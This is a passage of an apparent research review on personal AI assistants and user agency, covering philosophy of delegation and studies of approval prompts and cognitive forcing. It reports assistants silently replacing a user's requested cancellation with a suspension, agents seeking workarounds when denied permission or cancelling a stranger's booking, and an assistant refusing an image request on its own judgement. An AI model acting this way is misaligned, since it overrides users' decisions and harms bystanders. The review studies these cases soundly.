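If λ is 0.5 and the question raises P by 0.1, it improves the score as long as it raises U by more than 0.05. Finding out about a dangerous side effect would surely do that. So the index rewards an assistant for asking questions, but only when the answers are likely to improve the result.

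The main disagreement is about questions that don't change the result. Suppose the nurse's assistant correctly predicts that she will invest a smaller sum. The index then counts an evening she spends working through the decision as a loss, as it does the brother's reflection on his apology. Ding and colleagues could count the evening as a benefit, because she now understands her finances better and can defend her choice to her children.

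Both sides agree about many errands. Ding and colleagues accept almost complete delegation of routine, low-risk, reversible tasks, and Wu and colleagues want users to keep control of consequential decisions. But a company can measure supervision time in an afternoon, while finding out whether users have become more capable could take a year and require testing them without the assistant. Companies that want quick results will be tempted to measure supervision time instead.

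Ding and colleagues' approach has its own danger. To detect when someone needs support, their assistant would build a detailed model of the person, possibly using cameras, microphones and wearable sensors as well as messages. Its listed actions include nudging people towards healthier choices. It would also be better than any other assistant at detecting when its user is tired and easily led. Ding and colleagues therefore require that users consent and that they can inspect, correct and delete the assistant's memories. These conditions are sensible, but the nurse would still have to trust that a system built to influence her state of mind was doing so for her benefit.

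### Can honest assistants survive competition?

An assistant that treats other people fairly may cost its user money. If the other party's assistant in each deal exploits that fairness, honest users may lose out and eventually switch to less fair assistants.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, by Wallice Ao and Jiabin Wu, examines this possibility with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard model of situations where two people do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. With the numbers that Ao and Wu use as an illustration, each person's material payoff is:

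| | The other person cooperates | The other person cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You cheat | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Some people in the model are selfish and care only about these payoffs, so they always cheat when they can. The others are *conditional cooperators*, who get extra satisfaction worth b = 3 when both sides cooperate. For them, mutual cooperation is worth 6, more than the 5 they could get by cheating. But nobody can see which type the other person is.

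Without AI, a conditional cooperator has to guess. If the chance that the other person will cooperate is q, cooperating is worth 6q to her on average, and cheating is worth 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q. The two are equal when q is one half. Ao and Wu call this threshold κ:

κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S) = (1 − 0) / (3 + 3 − 5 + 1 − 0) = 1/2

Selfish people never cooperate, so if conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, they can't expect enough cooperation to risk cooperating themselves. Everyone then cheats and earns 1, even though many would have preferred to cooperate.

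Now suppose people can choose a "moral AI", an assistant that cannot cheat, and that everyone can see who has one. A conditional cooperator who meets such an assistant knows it will cooperate, so she cooperates too. If she chooses one herself, her payoff from meeting another conditional cooperator rises from 1, for mutual cheating, to 6, for mutual cooperation. Her payoff from meeting a selfish person falls from 1 to 0. The gain of 5 outweighs the loss of 1 once conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population, a much lower threshold than before.

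If they make up a third, the model predicts that 60% of them will choose the moral AI, which is a fifth of the whole population. People now cooperate where they previously all cheated. But selfish people gain the most from this, because they can cheat that fifth:

- Selfish people earn 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 on average.
- Conditional cooperators with an unconstrained assistant earn 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4.
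- Users of the moral AI earn 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1.

The conditional cooperators, whose restraint made cooperation possible, are no richer than before, though they do enjoy cooperating. Ao and Wu then assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. Under this assumption, the moral AI shrinks the share of conditional cooperators from a third of the population towards a sixth, at which point nobody wants the AI and everyone cheats again.

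This result depends on strong assumptions. Each pair meets only once, so nobody builds a reputation. The moral AI has to cooperate even with someone who has visibly kept the option of cheating. People's characters have to follow material success, although many people stay honest while watching cheats get rich. The model also describes a change in the mix of people, and doesn't show that using an honest assistant makes anyone less honest.

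Ao and Wu relax one of these assumptions by letting people see the other side's assistant and refuse to deal with it. Refusing yields less than the 3 each side gets from mutual cooperation. There is then a stable outcome in which everyone, including selfish people, chooses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. A selfish person who kept an unconstrained assistant would have nobody to cheat. Everyone gets 3, so conditional cooperators stop dwindling.

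However, the right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome. Other stable outcomes still favour selfish people, and conditional cooperators don't earn more in any of them. Refusal can therefore halt the decline of conditional cooperators but can't reverse it. The outcome a society reaches depends on what people expect from each other, so a few users who insist on dealing only with honest assistants may just lose business.

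They would also need to know which assistants are honest. Ao and Wu mention an existing standard for communication between agents, the Agent2Agent Protocol. Under it, each agent provides a card that describes its identity, its provider and what it can do, but does not certify that the agent won't cheat.

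## Which ideas from philosophy and religion help a user decide what not to hand over?

A user still has to decide what to hand over to her assistant, even if it works only for her, never flatters her and is honest with everyone it deals with. Philosophers and religious writers have thought about similar choices for centuries, because people could already let priests, doctors, servants and machines do things for them. Few of these writers had anything like a personal assistant in mind, so their ideas need some adapting. Each idea also leads to bad choices if a user applies it to everything.

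### Thinking for yourself

Immanuel Kant's *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) is a well-known warning against letting others think for us. Kant describes enlightenment as leaving *immaturity*, in which people can't use their own understanding without someone else's guidance. He calls this immaturity self-incurred when people have enough understanding but lack the courage or resolve to use it. "I have no need to think, if only I can pay," he writes. His examples are relying on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience, and a doctor to decide what to eat, and people can now rely on an AI assistant for all three.

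Kant adds that immaturity is comfortable and that those who guide us have reasons to keep us immature. He compares immature people to toddlers in a walking frame. They would learn to walk after a few falls, but their guardians have frightened them out of trying.

Before handing over a judgement, a user could therefore ask whether they can't make it or just don't want to. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a blood test lacks medical knowledge, not courage. But someone who knows that a colleague is bullying a trainee, and asks the assistant whether to report it in the hope that it will say no, is using it as a substitute for their own conscience, like the pastor in Kant's essay.

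The test allows some obedience. Kant thought that an officer on duty should follow orders, and that a clergyman could teach doctrines he doubted, because both were acting in someone else's name. For the same reason, he probably wouldn't have objected to an assistant writing a company's holiday notice.

But people also let others think for them for reasons besides laziness and cowardice. A woman with two jobs who lets her assistant choose a pension fund may be short of time. Someone may also be immature because other people have kept them that way. Kant remarks that the guardians have persuaded "the entire fairer sex" that thinking for themselves is dangerous. But the law in his day also treated women as minors, which they couldn't change through courage alone.

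Courage is also of little use to people who haven't worked out what they want. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about other desires, such as wanting not to want the drug. He imagined two addicts with the same craving, one who hates it and wants to act on his desire to quit instead, and another who is glad to be an addict. He also described a *wanton*, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt thought caring about this was essential to being a person.

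This is a problem for assistants that learn from what their users do. Wu and colleagues want an assistant to work out its user's values partly from records of past behaviour, though they acknowledge that people can behave inconsistently. If Frankfurt's two addicts bought the same drug equally often, their records would look identical. An assistant that notices a man ordering a takeaway at ten every night may start ordering it for him, even though he would much rather be someone who cooks.

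Frankfurt's idea suggests letting an assistant act on a desire only if you want that desire to guide you, and telling it about wishes that your behaviour doesn't show. This assumes you have such wishes. *Are we offloading too much of our thinking to AI?* (Jun, 2026) discusses "The Perfect Match", a 2012 short story by Ken Liu in which an assistant called Tilly recommends its user's breakfast, his music and the woman he should date. He no longer knows what he would have chosen himself, so he has nothing to compare Tilly's suggestions with.

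Second-order desires can have bad origins too. If an assistant spends two years telling the man that busy people don't cook, he may come to want the takeaway and be pleased that he wants it. His desire would then pass Frankfurt's test. In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson objected more generally that second-order desires are only more desires, so it isn't clear why they should count more than other desires as the person's own.

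### Thinking with other people

You can check whether a desire is really yours by discussing it with someone else. Philosophers who defend *relational autonomy*, many of them feminists, argue that self-government always depends on other people. We learn to make judgements from parents, teachers and friends, and we keep making them partly because others take them seriously. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several versions of the idea in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). Some philosophers think relationships only help to make us autonomous, while others think having the right kind of relationships is part of being autonomous. On either view, needing help is normal, and good help leaves you better able to speak for yourself.

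Andrea Westlund's account of autonomy is the most useful for deciding what to delegate. She argues that autonomous people are ready to answer for their commitments when others question them. This helps with Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he likes and moves to a new city for his job. The wife is happy to do these things and may even want to have these desires, so it is hard for Frankfurt to say what is wrong. On Westlund's account, she isn't governing herself if she can only repeat that her husband knows best when a friend asks why she lives this way.

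The same goes for someone who can only repeat that the assistant knows best. A father who has an assistant choose his daughter's school should be able to tell her why he agreed, and give her reasons she can argue with rather than just saying that the school scored highest.

This test favours people who are good at explaining themselves. A shy person may have excellent reasons but be unable to state them, while a fluent person may repeat reasons that came from the assistant. Relationships can also make people less free. If a woman's family makes all her decisions, using an assistant may be her first chance to tell an adviser what she wants.

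### Results without the practice

In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), the philosopher Albert Borgmann asked what people lose when a machine gives them the same result with less work. His main example is a wood-burning stove, for which the father cut wood, the children filled the firebox and the mother lit the fire each morning. The stove gave the family shared tasks and a place to gather. Central heating provides warmth but neither the tasks nor the gathering place.

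Borgmann called something like central heating a *device*, because it delivers a result with almost no effort from the user and its workings are out of sight. He contrasted devices with *focal practices*, activities such as cooking and eating together that help structure a person's life. He wanted people to keep using technology, but to protect a few of these practices and use technology to support them.

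Before handing over a job, a user can ask what it provides besides the result. Chasing a refund usually provides nothing else. But a couple who plan a holiday together may enjoy the planning, learn what each of them is hoping for, and have their disagreements before they leave. If an assistant planned the trip, they could miss these benefits even if the itinerary were better.

Almost any chore can look meaningful to someone who doesn't have to do it. The mother who got up in the cold to light the stove might have preferred central heating. So Borgmann's idea works best when the people who do the work decide whether it is worth keeping.

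In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic and Catholic priest Ivan Illich praised tools that people can use as much or as little as they like, for purposes they choose themselves. The telephone was one of his examples, because no official decides what callers say. He opposed tools that replace people's abilities and leave them dependent on experts and large systems.

He also thought that a useful tool could spread so far that it defeated its own purpose. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), he estimated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles:

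7,500 miles ÷ 1,600 hours ≈ 4.7 miles an hour

That is not much faster than walking. But the man couldn't go back to walking, because builders had spread the city out, assuming everyone had a car. Illich called this a *radical monopoly*.

The rule for users is to prefer help that adds to what they can do over help that replaces it. Suppose someone receives a confusing letter from a benefits office. An assistant that explains the letter makes them better able to deal with the office, but one that silently handles everything may leave them not knowing what they are owed. Ivey Business Journal's *Learning Agency in an AI World* describes a talk by the computer engineer Atrisha Sarkar, who hopes, as Illich might have, that AI agents will let people choose how their software works instead of taking whatever companies sell them.

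However, enlarging and replacing can be hard to tell apart. For a person with severe dyslexia, an assistant that writes whole letters may be their only way to write to anyone. And no individual can stop a radical monopoly. If schools, landlords and clinics start sending more forms than anyone can fill in unaided, people will need assistants to keep up, however carefully each of them delegates.

### What should stay human?

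Religious accounts start from a view of what a person is. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, feelings and relationships, and is not just the ability to perform tasks. One of its examples is a friend who knows the right word to say. A machine might produce the same word, but the friend has learned it through self-examination and by dealing with other people.

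The Vatican's note on AI says that people who use AI for a task are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated" and shouldn't depend on it too much for decisions. It also says that using AI to deceive people in human relationships is wrong. AI may help people form real connections but shouldn't replace those connections, and the note includes consoling those in sorrow among the things that people have to do themselves.

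Part of the case for not handing some things over rests on AI's limits. According to the Vatican, AI can't currently replicate moral discernment and can only simulate empathy. A user whose assistant gives better advice than her friends may decide that the first claim is out of date and ignore the rest of the case. A stronger argument doesn't depend on AI's limits. If I owe a friend comfort, neither a more eloquent stranger nor a machine can fulfill that duty for me. People who don't believe that God created humans in his image can accept this argument too.

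Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in an encyclical, a more authoritative document. The Vatican's announcement of *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) describes its theme as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers in the industrial age. The link to industrial labor can be compared with Illich's worry about radical monopolies, since factory workers could not protect themselves from bad factories through good personal habits alone.

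The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, created a Council on AI Ethics in February 2026. Its 19 members include lawyers, engineers, philosophers and theologians. *Offloading Ourselves* (The New Atlantis, 2026), the council's founding essay, argues that before asking what to do about AI, we should ask "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?" Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist who commented on a draft, summarises the rest in The Hastings Center's *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*. She writes that the council members agree that habits matter in moral life and that people need relationships and physical care. They then consider what happens when people hand over memory, shared understanding, agency and love.

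The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described a "plastic flower syndrome" in which people become so used to imitations that a real flower surprises them. Berlinger says she is now surprised when the voice on a customer-service call turns out to be human.

The council's question shifts attention from a single task to how doing it this way a hundred times would change you. This helps with decisions that seem too small to matter, such as letting an assistant answer your mother's texts. But it doesn't settle what kind of person you should become, and the council accepts that people in a pluralistic society will answer differently. Berlinger also points out that people and institutions don't always show empathy, and she appreciates that someone designed an AI to show it.

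### When "humanity" means habit or privilege

A user who followed all this advice might never delegate anything, and would have less control over her life as a result. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. He compared deliberate thought to a cavalry charge, which needs fresh horses and should be made only at decisive moments.

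Wu and colleagues hold a similar view of assistants. In one of their examples, an assistant manages a user's investments and pauses a planned purchase if a market change would push it past her chosen risk limit. She has thought carefully about risk once and can change her mind later. She arguably has more control over her money than someone who watches prices all day and sells in a panic.

Relying on other people's thinking is also very old. Lenz (2026), in *Cognitive offloading*, credits the philosopher Victor Kumar with the point that reading is a kind of offloading too. Schopenhauer complained that when we read, someone else thinks for us, and the first item on Kant's list of guardians was a book. Few people now believe reading makes them immature, but Lenz doesn't think past success settles the matter and still worries about deskilling. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making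 us stupid?*, conclude that the risks of offloading to AI depend on how people use it.

Sceptics can also say that people often praise a practice for its "humanity" just because they are used to it. Etiquette writers long told readers to write condolence letters by hand, but hardly anyone would now call a typed one inhuman.

Or the word may describe a privilege. The economist Tyler Cowen says that AI has freed him to read Trollope. MacLean, in *Not Letting AI Master Us*, doubts that most people will use the time so well. But a person with two jobs who spends the extra hour asleep has also used it well. The Ivey Business Journal article calls being deliberate about AI a luxury that not everyone may be able to enjoy, and cites a philosopher who points out that not everyone has full autonomy yet. It makes little sense to tell people to protect their autonomy if they have never had much of it.

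These objections hold for many tasks, and they provide a good test for the rest, which is whether anyone would miss more than the custom if people stopped doing the task themselves. People lost some charm when they stopped writing letters by hand, but if they stopped thinking about their bereaved friends, those friends would lose something that poor people value as much as rich people do.

### The condolence letter

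A man hears that an old friend's father has died. He types and deletes "I'm so sorry, I don't know what to say" four times. His assistant could search twenty years of his email, find the summer when her father taught them both to sail, and write about it in his style. The letter would be better than anything he could write, and she would probably keep it.

Nobody discussed here would object if the assistant found her new address or reminded him of the funeral. It could also ask him what he remembers about her father and what she might be feeling. Similarly, according to *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us*, when a colleague annoys Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, he has Claude ask him questions about how the other person feels, and finds that this helps him have the difficult conversation.

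The disagreements begin when the assistant writes the words. The table gives a plausible reading of what each idea implies.

| Idea | He supplies the memories, the assistant drafts, he revises | The assistant writes it all from his emails, he approves |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | Fine if he can't find the words, but not if he is afraid to try | No |
| Frankfurt | Fine if he wants to be a friend who writes this way | The same |
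| Relational autonomy | Yes | No, unless he could answer for what it says |
| Borgmann | Doubtful, since finding the words is part of mourning with her | No |
| Illich | Yes, if it helps him say what he means | No |
| Vatican | Yes, if it doesn't mislead her | No |
| The AI ethics council | Depends on the habit it forms | No |
| Sceptics | Yes | Yes, if it comforts her more |

The sceptics' answer in the last column deserves a proper reply. A condolence letter is for the bereaved person, so it seems self-indulgent for the user to send her a worse letter than his assistant could write, for the sake of his own character. If she needed a lift to the funeral, he wouldn't make her walk there with him just because he found walking more meaningful.

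But a lift is just as useful whoever drives, while a letter comforts her partly because she believes he sat down and remembered her father. If he didn't, she is taking comfort from something false. In February 2023, an office at Vanderbilt University emailed students about a mass shooting at another university, with a note at the bottom saying that it had used ChatGPT to write the message. Students were angry, and a dean apologised. This is weak evidence about friends, since the sender was an institution and ChatGPT was new at the time. Still, the words were ordinary, and the students objected to how the office had produced them. A shop-bought card avoids the problem because everyone can see that the sender didn't write the verse.

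He doesn't owe her a full account of how he wrote the letter. She might also be a little disappointed to learn he wrote it in ten minutes on a train. It matters more whether the letter would still comfort her if she knew how he wrote it.

When he supplies the memories and the assistant writes the draft, the right choice depends largely on why he wants help. If he is dyslexic or is writing in his third language, the draft may let him say exactly what he means, and Illich's idea is a better guide than Borgmann's. If he writes well and only wants to avoid an uncomfortable half-hour, Kant and Borgmann are right that he should write it himself.

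What he does with the help also matters. Suppose he has forgotten the sailing and the assistant reminds him, as a mutual friend might. He thinks about it for a while and remembers her father laughing when the boat capsized. Because he now remembers the day himself, he can answer when she writes back to ask what her father shouted. If he had only glanced at a finished letter and approved it, he might have to ask the assistant.

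The best letter is probably three or four plain sentences of his own, perhaps about the boat. They may be clumsy, but she is unlikely to mind. If he wouldn't write otherwise, a letter drafted by the assistant is better than silence, as long as he has read it carefully and means it. Frankfurt's idea helps least here because it lets the man settle the matter by deciding what kind of friend he wants to be, even though his friend has an interest in that too.

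### What to ask before delegating

Together, these ideas suggest five questions:

1. Am I unable to do this, or am I avoiding it?
2. Do I want to be someone who acts on this desire?
3. Could I explain the result to the people it affects, and would they mind knowing how I produced it?
4. Would doing it myself give anyone something that the result alone wouldn't?
5. If I always delegated this, what would I no longer be able to do, and would I care?

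For an internet bill, a user can answer the questions in a few seconds and hand the job over. When the answers conflict, the third question should usually count most, because a user may give up their own skill or pleasure but has no right to decide for a friend that she can do without their attention. Even when an answer is worrying, the user may still be able to hand over part of the job. The man can let his assistant find the address, the date of the funeral and a photograph of the boat, and then write the letter himself.

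## What can users do to keep their agency, and does it work?

Users who have decided what not to hand over to an assistant still have to keep to that decision on a busy day, when it could finish the job in seconds. Eight practices might help. The table matches each to the moral danger it mainly addresses: doing wrong through the assistant, being changed by using it, or being governed by it.

| Practice | Danger | Main cost | Evidence |
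|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a view before asking | Being governed | Time | Tested directly, with mixed results |
| Giving limits as well as a goal | Doing wrong | Foresight | Inferred from experiments on dishonesty |
| Asking for the other party's side | Doing wrong | Discomfort | Inferred |
| Requiring approval for acts that affect others | Doing wrong | Interruptions | Approval tested directly, with poor results |
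| Keeping some messages in one's own words | Being changed | Time, sometimes quality | Partly tested |
| Practising without the assistant | Being changed | Time | Inferred |
| Binding oneself in advance | All three | Flexibility | Partly tested |
| Asking a friend or colleague | Being governed | Other people's time | Inferred |

Even the direct tests are imperfect evidence about ordinary users, because in most of them the researchers' software made people stop and think. People at home have to choose to do that every time.

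### Thinking before seeing the answer

Before asking an assistant about something important, a user can write down a tentative answer and a reason for it. They can then compare the assistant's answer with their own and notice whether it changes their mind. Software can also make people think before they see or accept an AI's advice, a technique called *cognitive forcing*.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an early experiment in which people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

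When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing groups. But people with no AI found the right ingredient on these questions 49% of the time, compared with 27% in the forcing groups. Across all the questions, forcing made no clear difference to accuracy. There was also no clear difference between choosing first and just waiting 30 seconds.

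Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing, along with its draft. People who first had to identify the plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who had to consider what would happen if a step changed. But neither group clearly did better than people who got no such questions, and one adjusted analysis linked identifying assumptions to lower accuracy.

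The most encouraging recent test had people give reasons for accepting or rejecting AI suggestions. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students received eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal they had written. Four were deliberately bad, including one that cited invented references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the bad ones, while those who also had to write down their reasons accepted 41% and were no less likely to accept the good ones. Many of the reasons were shallow, so pausing to write may have mattered more than what students wrote. A user could do the same by writing one line about why a message is right before approving it.

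Thinking first also takes time that people may not have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people conflicting documents and asked them to write an essay defending a decision. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first or last third of the time, and some not at all. The table shows their average essay scores.

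| Chatbot available | With 10 minutes | With 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start. Those given 30 minutes scored higher if they began alone, although no difference between two individual groups was statistically clear. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied between groups, so they probably couldn't tell which arrangement helped them. This supports forming a view before using the chatbot when choosing a job or a school, but not when filling in a form due in ten minutes.

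If a person's first view is "I don't know", that is worth writing down too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

### Questions instead of answers

An assistant can also leave the thinking to its user by only asking questions. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites an experiment in which people spotted flawed reasoning more accurately when an AI framed its feedback as questions than when it explained the flaw.

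In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) compared a questions-only assistant with ordinary ChatGPT, five other designs that made people do more work, and writing without an assistant. Each of the 24 participants wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words with each method. They rated from 1 to 5 how much the writing felt like their own, and later tried to recall what they had written.

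The average rating was 2.00 with ChatGPT, 4.25 with the questions-only assistant and 4.71 when people wrote alone. Recall scores were 38%, 78% and 88%, respectively. People took about six minutes with the questions-only assistant, twice as long as with ChatGPT and longer on average than when they wrote alone.

For a short message, people got less from the questions-only assistant than from writing alone, and it took more of their time. Questions probably help more when someone is stuck or hasn't considered part of the problem. One participant, who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information, found them frustrating.

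### Keeping one's own words, and keeping in practice

These results give some support to writing important personal messages oneself. But Chen and Gero's participants wrote about topics such as nuclear power, and nobody received their paragraphs, so the study doesn't show whether writing an apology oneself repairs a friendship better than approving a good AI draft.

A message can still feel like one's own when AI helped write it. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), an informal survey, found that people's sense of ownership depended on the process, on keeping a personal voice and on understanding the result. Some also felt ownership when AI helped them do something beyond their own abilities. Someone who struggles to write may lose little by using an AI draft, provided they change what isn't true to them.

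Occasionally writing without AI could also help people maintain their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who supervise AI agents regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they can still judge it. This is an inference from research on automation, and nobody seems to have tested how much practice people need. Experienced people may need little, since the patent lawyers kept their skills after three months of using AI. Learners probably need much more, because the evidence that AI use harms skills is strongest for them.

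It makes sense for users to practise on ordinary cases as well as hard ones. A manager who writes feedback herself only when someone is about to lose their job is practising when a mistake would do the most harm.

### Saying how, and asking who else is involved

Someone selling a car through an assistant can give it limits as well as a goal: tell buyers about the gearbox, don't invent other offers, and don't accept less than £4,000. In the die-roll experiments, people were far more honest when they had to write rules than when they set a goal on a dial, but nobody has shown that writing rules makes people more honest when they use a personal assistant.

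Writing limits also takes foresight, and Andrew Bird would have needed an unusual amount to forbid his agent from cancelling a stranger's place in a gym class. Forbidding one method may not be enough either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are built to look for another way when they are denied permission. A limit on results, such as "nobody else may lose a booking because of this", covers more cases.

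After a quarrel, the user can ask the assistant for the other person's side. Instead of "Was I wrong?", which invites reassurance, the user can ask "What would my sister say happened, and which of my messages would she point to?" The answer may include something the user left out. In the sycophancy experiments, flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's view, so asking for it should help, but this is also an inference.

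Zhi and colleagues offer some indirect support. Among people given 30 minutes for the task, those who got the chatbot only near the end wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, and made about as many arguments. They had time to form a view before seeing arguments they had missed. But *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that conversations with AI temporarily shifted people's values towards a personal focus, even though the researchers had told the models to support people's reasoning without recommending anything. So a neutral assistant may not be enough to make someone think about other people, such as a sister.

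Hearing the other side can also do harm. Someone whose partner bullies them doesn't need an eloquent defence of the partner, and may get more help from a person who has seen how the partner behaves.

### Approval rules that people will read

An assistant that asks for approval before doing something that affects someone else gives its user a chance to stop a wrong, but only if the user reads the request. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of AI agent users, 13 of 16 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the agents had acted on automatic approval.

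Users might keep their agency by setting rules in advance for what an assistant may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

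The first group approved or rejected every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing things, deleting things, and reading private information.

The people who set rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who checked everything and 54% for those with the AI reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without further effort. People in all three groups felt about equally in control.

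This is discouraging but not conclusive. Users may welcome some actions they didn't request, such as a suggestion to buy $12 of travel insurance. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group that set rules, so the groups may have differed in other ways. And none of the actions left a stranger worse off, so we don't know whether people would read more carefully if one did.

Still, "ask" seems to be a weak rule when it applies to almost everything. A user could reserve it for actions that affect other people or are hard to undo, let the assistant do harmless errands without asking, and set "never" for actions they already know they would refuse. They could also have the assistant begin each request for approval by saying who the action affects and whether the user can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that software companies build in something similar, with stronger warnings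 for actions that are hard to undo.

### When the user changes course

An assistant that remembers its user can keep following a plan after the user has dropped it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested whether people notice this. In the main experiment, 360 people invested an imaginary $10,000 in a start-up and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. When a major backer pulled out, they chose to withdraw and asked for a letter cancelling their investment.

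The assistant's replies followed a script. For some people, it wrote the cancellation letter they had asked for, and 88.3% sent it. For another 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and it didn't mention the change. These people could get a cancellation letter by asking for the right correction, but only seven (11.7%) sent one, while 45 (75%) sent the suspension letter. People rated this assistant as no more likely to be questioning their decision than the one that did as asked.

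Some of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter may have been happy with suspension. Even when the assistant complied, 43% of people said at the end that they would rather suspend than cancel, which suggests that many weren't firmly committed to an imaginary decision to cancel. But 11 of the 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

Real models can make the same substitution. Yang had six of them help a simulated founder prepare to list a company on the stock market. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, only 9 carried out that decision, 36 changed it to a pause or delay, and 45 included no email.

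In another scenario, when the requested message contradicted the earlier conversation, models wrote it in 197 of 270 attempts. When Yang put the same kind of request to five of the models in a new conversation, they wrote it in all 130 attempts. So a user who has changed their mind could start a new conversation, then check what the message commits them to as well as how it sounds. This may work less well with an assistant that carries notes from one conversation to the next, which Yang didn't test.

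Users can also tell an assistant to raise objections openly and separately from the document, which at least leaves the decision with the user. In the investment experiment, open objections deterred many people from sending a letter, but every letter they did send was a cancellation.

### Binding oneself in advance

Sometimes a user wants the assistant to hold them to an earlier decision. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn how a project worked and so told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete section, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. In another case, the user hadn't agreed to any rule, but the assistant refused to make one more image because it had decided that the user was procrastinating.

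Setting rules in advance can help people resist temptation because they don't yet know what they would gain by breaking them. For example, before a landlord has a tenant he wants to get rid of, he could tell his assistant never to search for tenants' personal information. The evidence comes from narrower cases: Yan's "never" rules, the specific bans that made models more honest in the die-roll task, and the players who cooperated more when they chose or programmed an agent before the game began. None of these studies followed people who later wanted to break their own rules.

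Most users can also cancel such a rule in seconds, like the man in OpenAI's example who only has to confirm that he wants the cake. Someone who needs a firmer commitment may have to involve another person, for example by giving a partner the password that changes the setting. This makes mistakes harder to correct, so a rule should probably have an end date and an exception for emergencies.

### Friends and colleagues

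A friend can notice things that the user and the assistant both miss, such as when the user's messages all start to sound the same or when he hasn't mentioned his brother for months. The friend can also ask him to explain a decision in his own words.

In the closest experiment, advice from a person made no difference to what people did. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a study of 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed how much they gave. The human advisers were strangers in a single conversation, so this is weak evidence about advice from a friend who will later ask how things turned out.

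Mitchell and colleagues suggest a second reviewer for important actions, and recommend that the person checking an AI's work not benefit from approving it. The principle is useful even though few people want a reviewer for their private lives. Someone selling a car could show the advert to a friend who has nothing to gain from the sale. This takes up the friend's time and can reduce other people's privacy, since asking for advice about a quarrel means telling someone about it.

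### One person's week

Leah has just started managing a small team at a charity. She is selling her car, has quarrelled with her sister, and has a father who lives alone. Her assistant can read her email and calendar, spend money and send messages. She might divide ten tasks like this:

| Task | Decision | Approval rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute an internet bill | Hand over | Allow, but claim only what the bill supports | Doing it herself adds nothing |
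| Book a dentist's appointment | Hand over | Allow in free slots; never change anyone else's booking | A mistake is easy to fix |
| Move a team meeting | Hand over | Ask first | Colleagues must rearrange their day |
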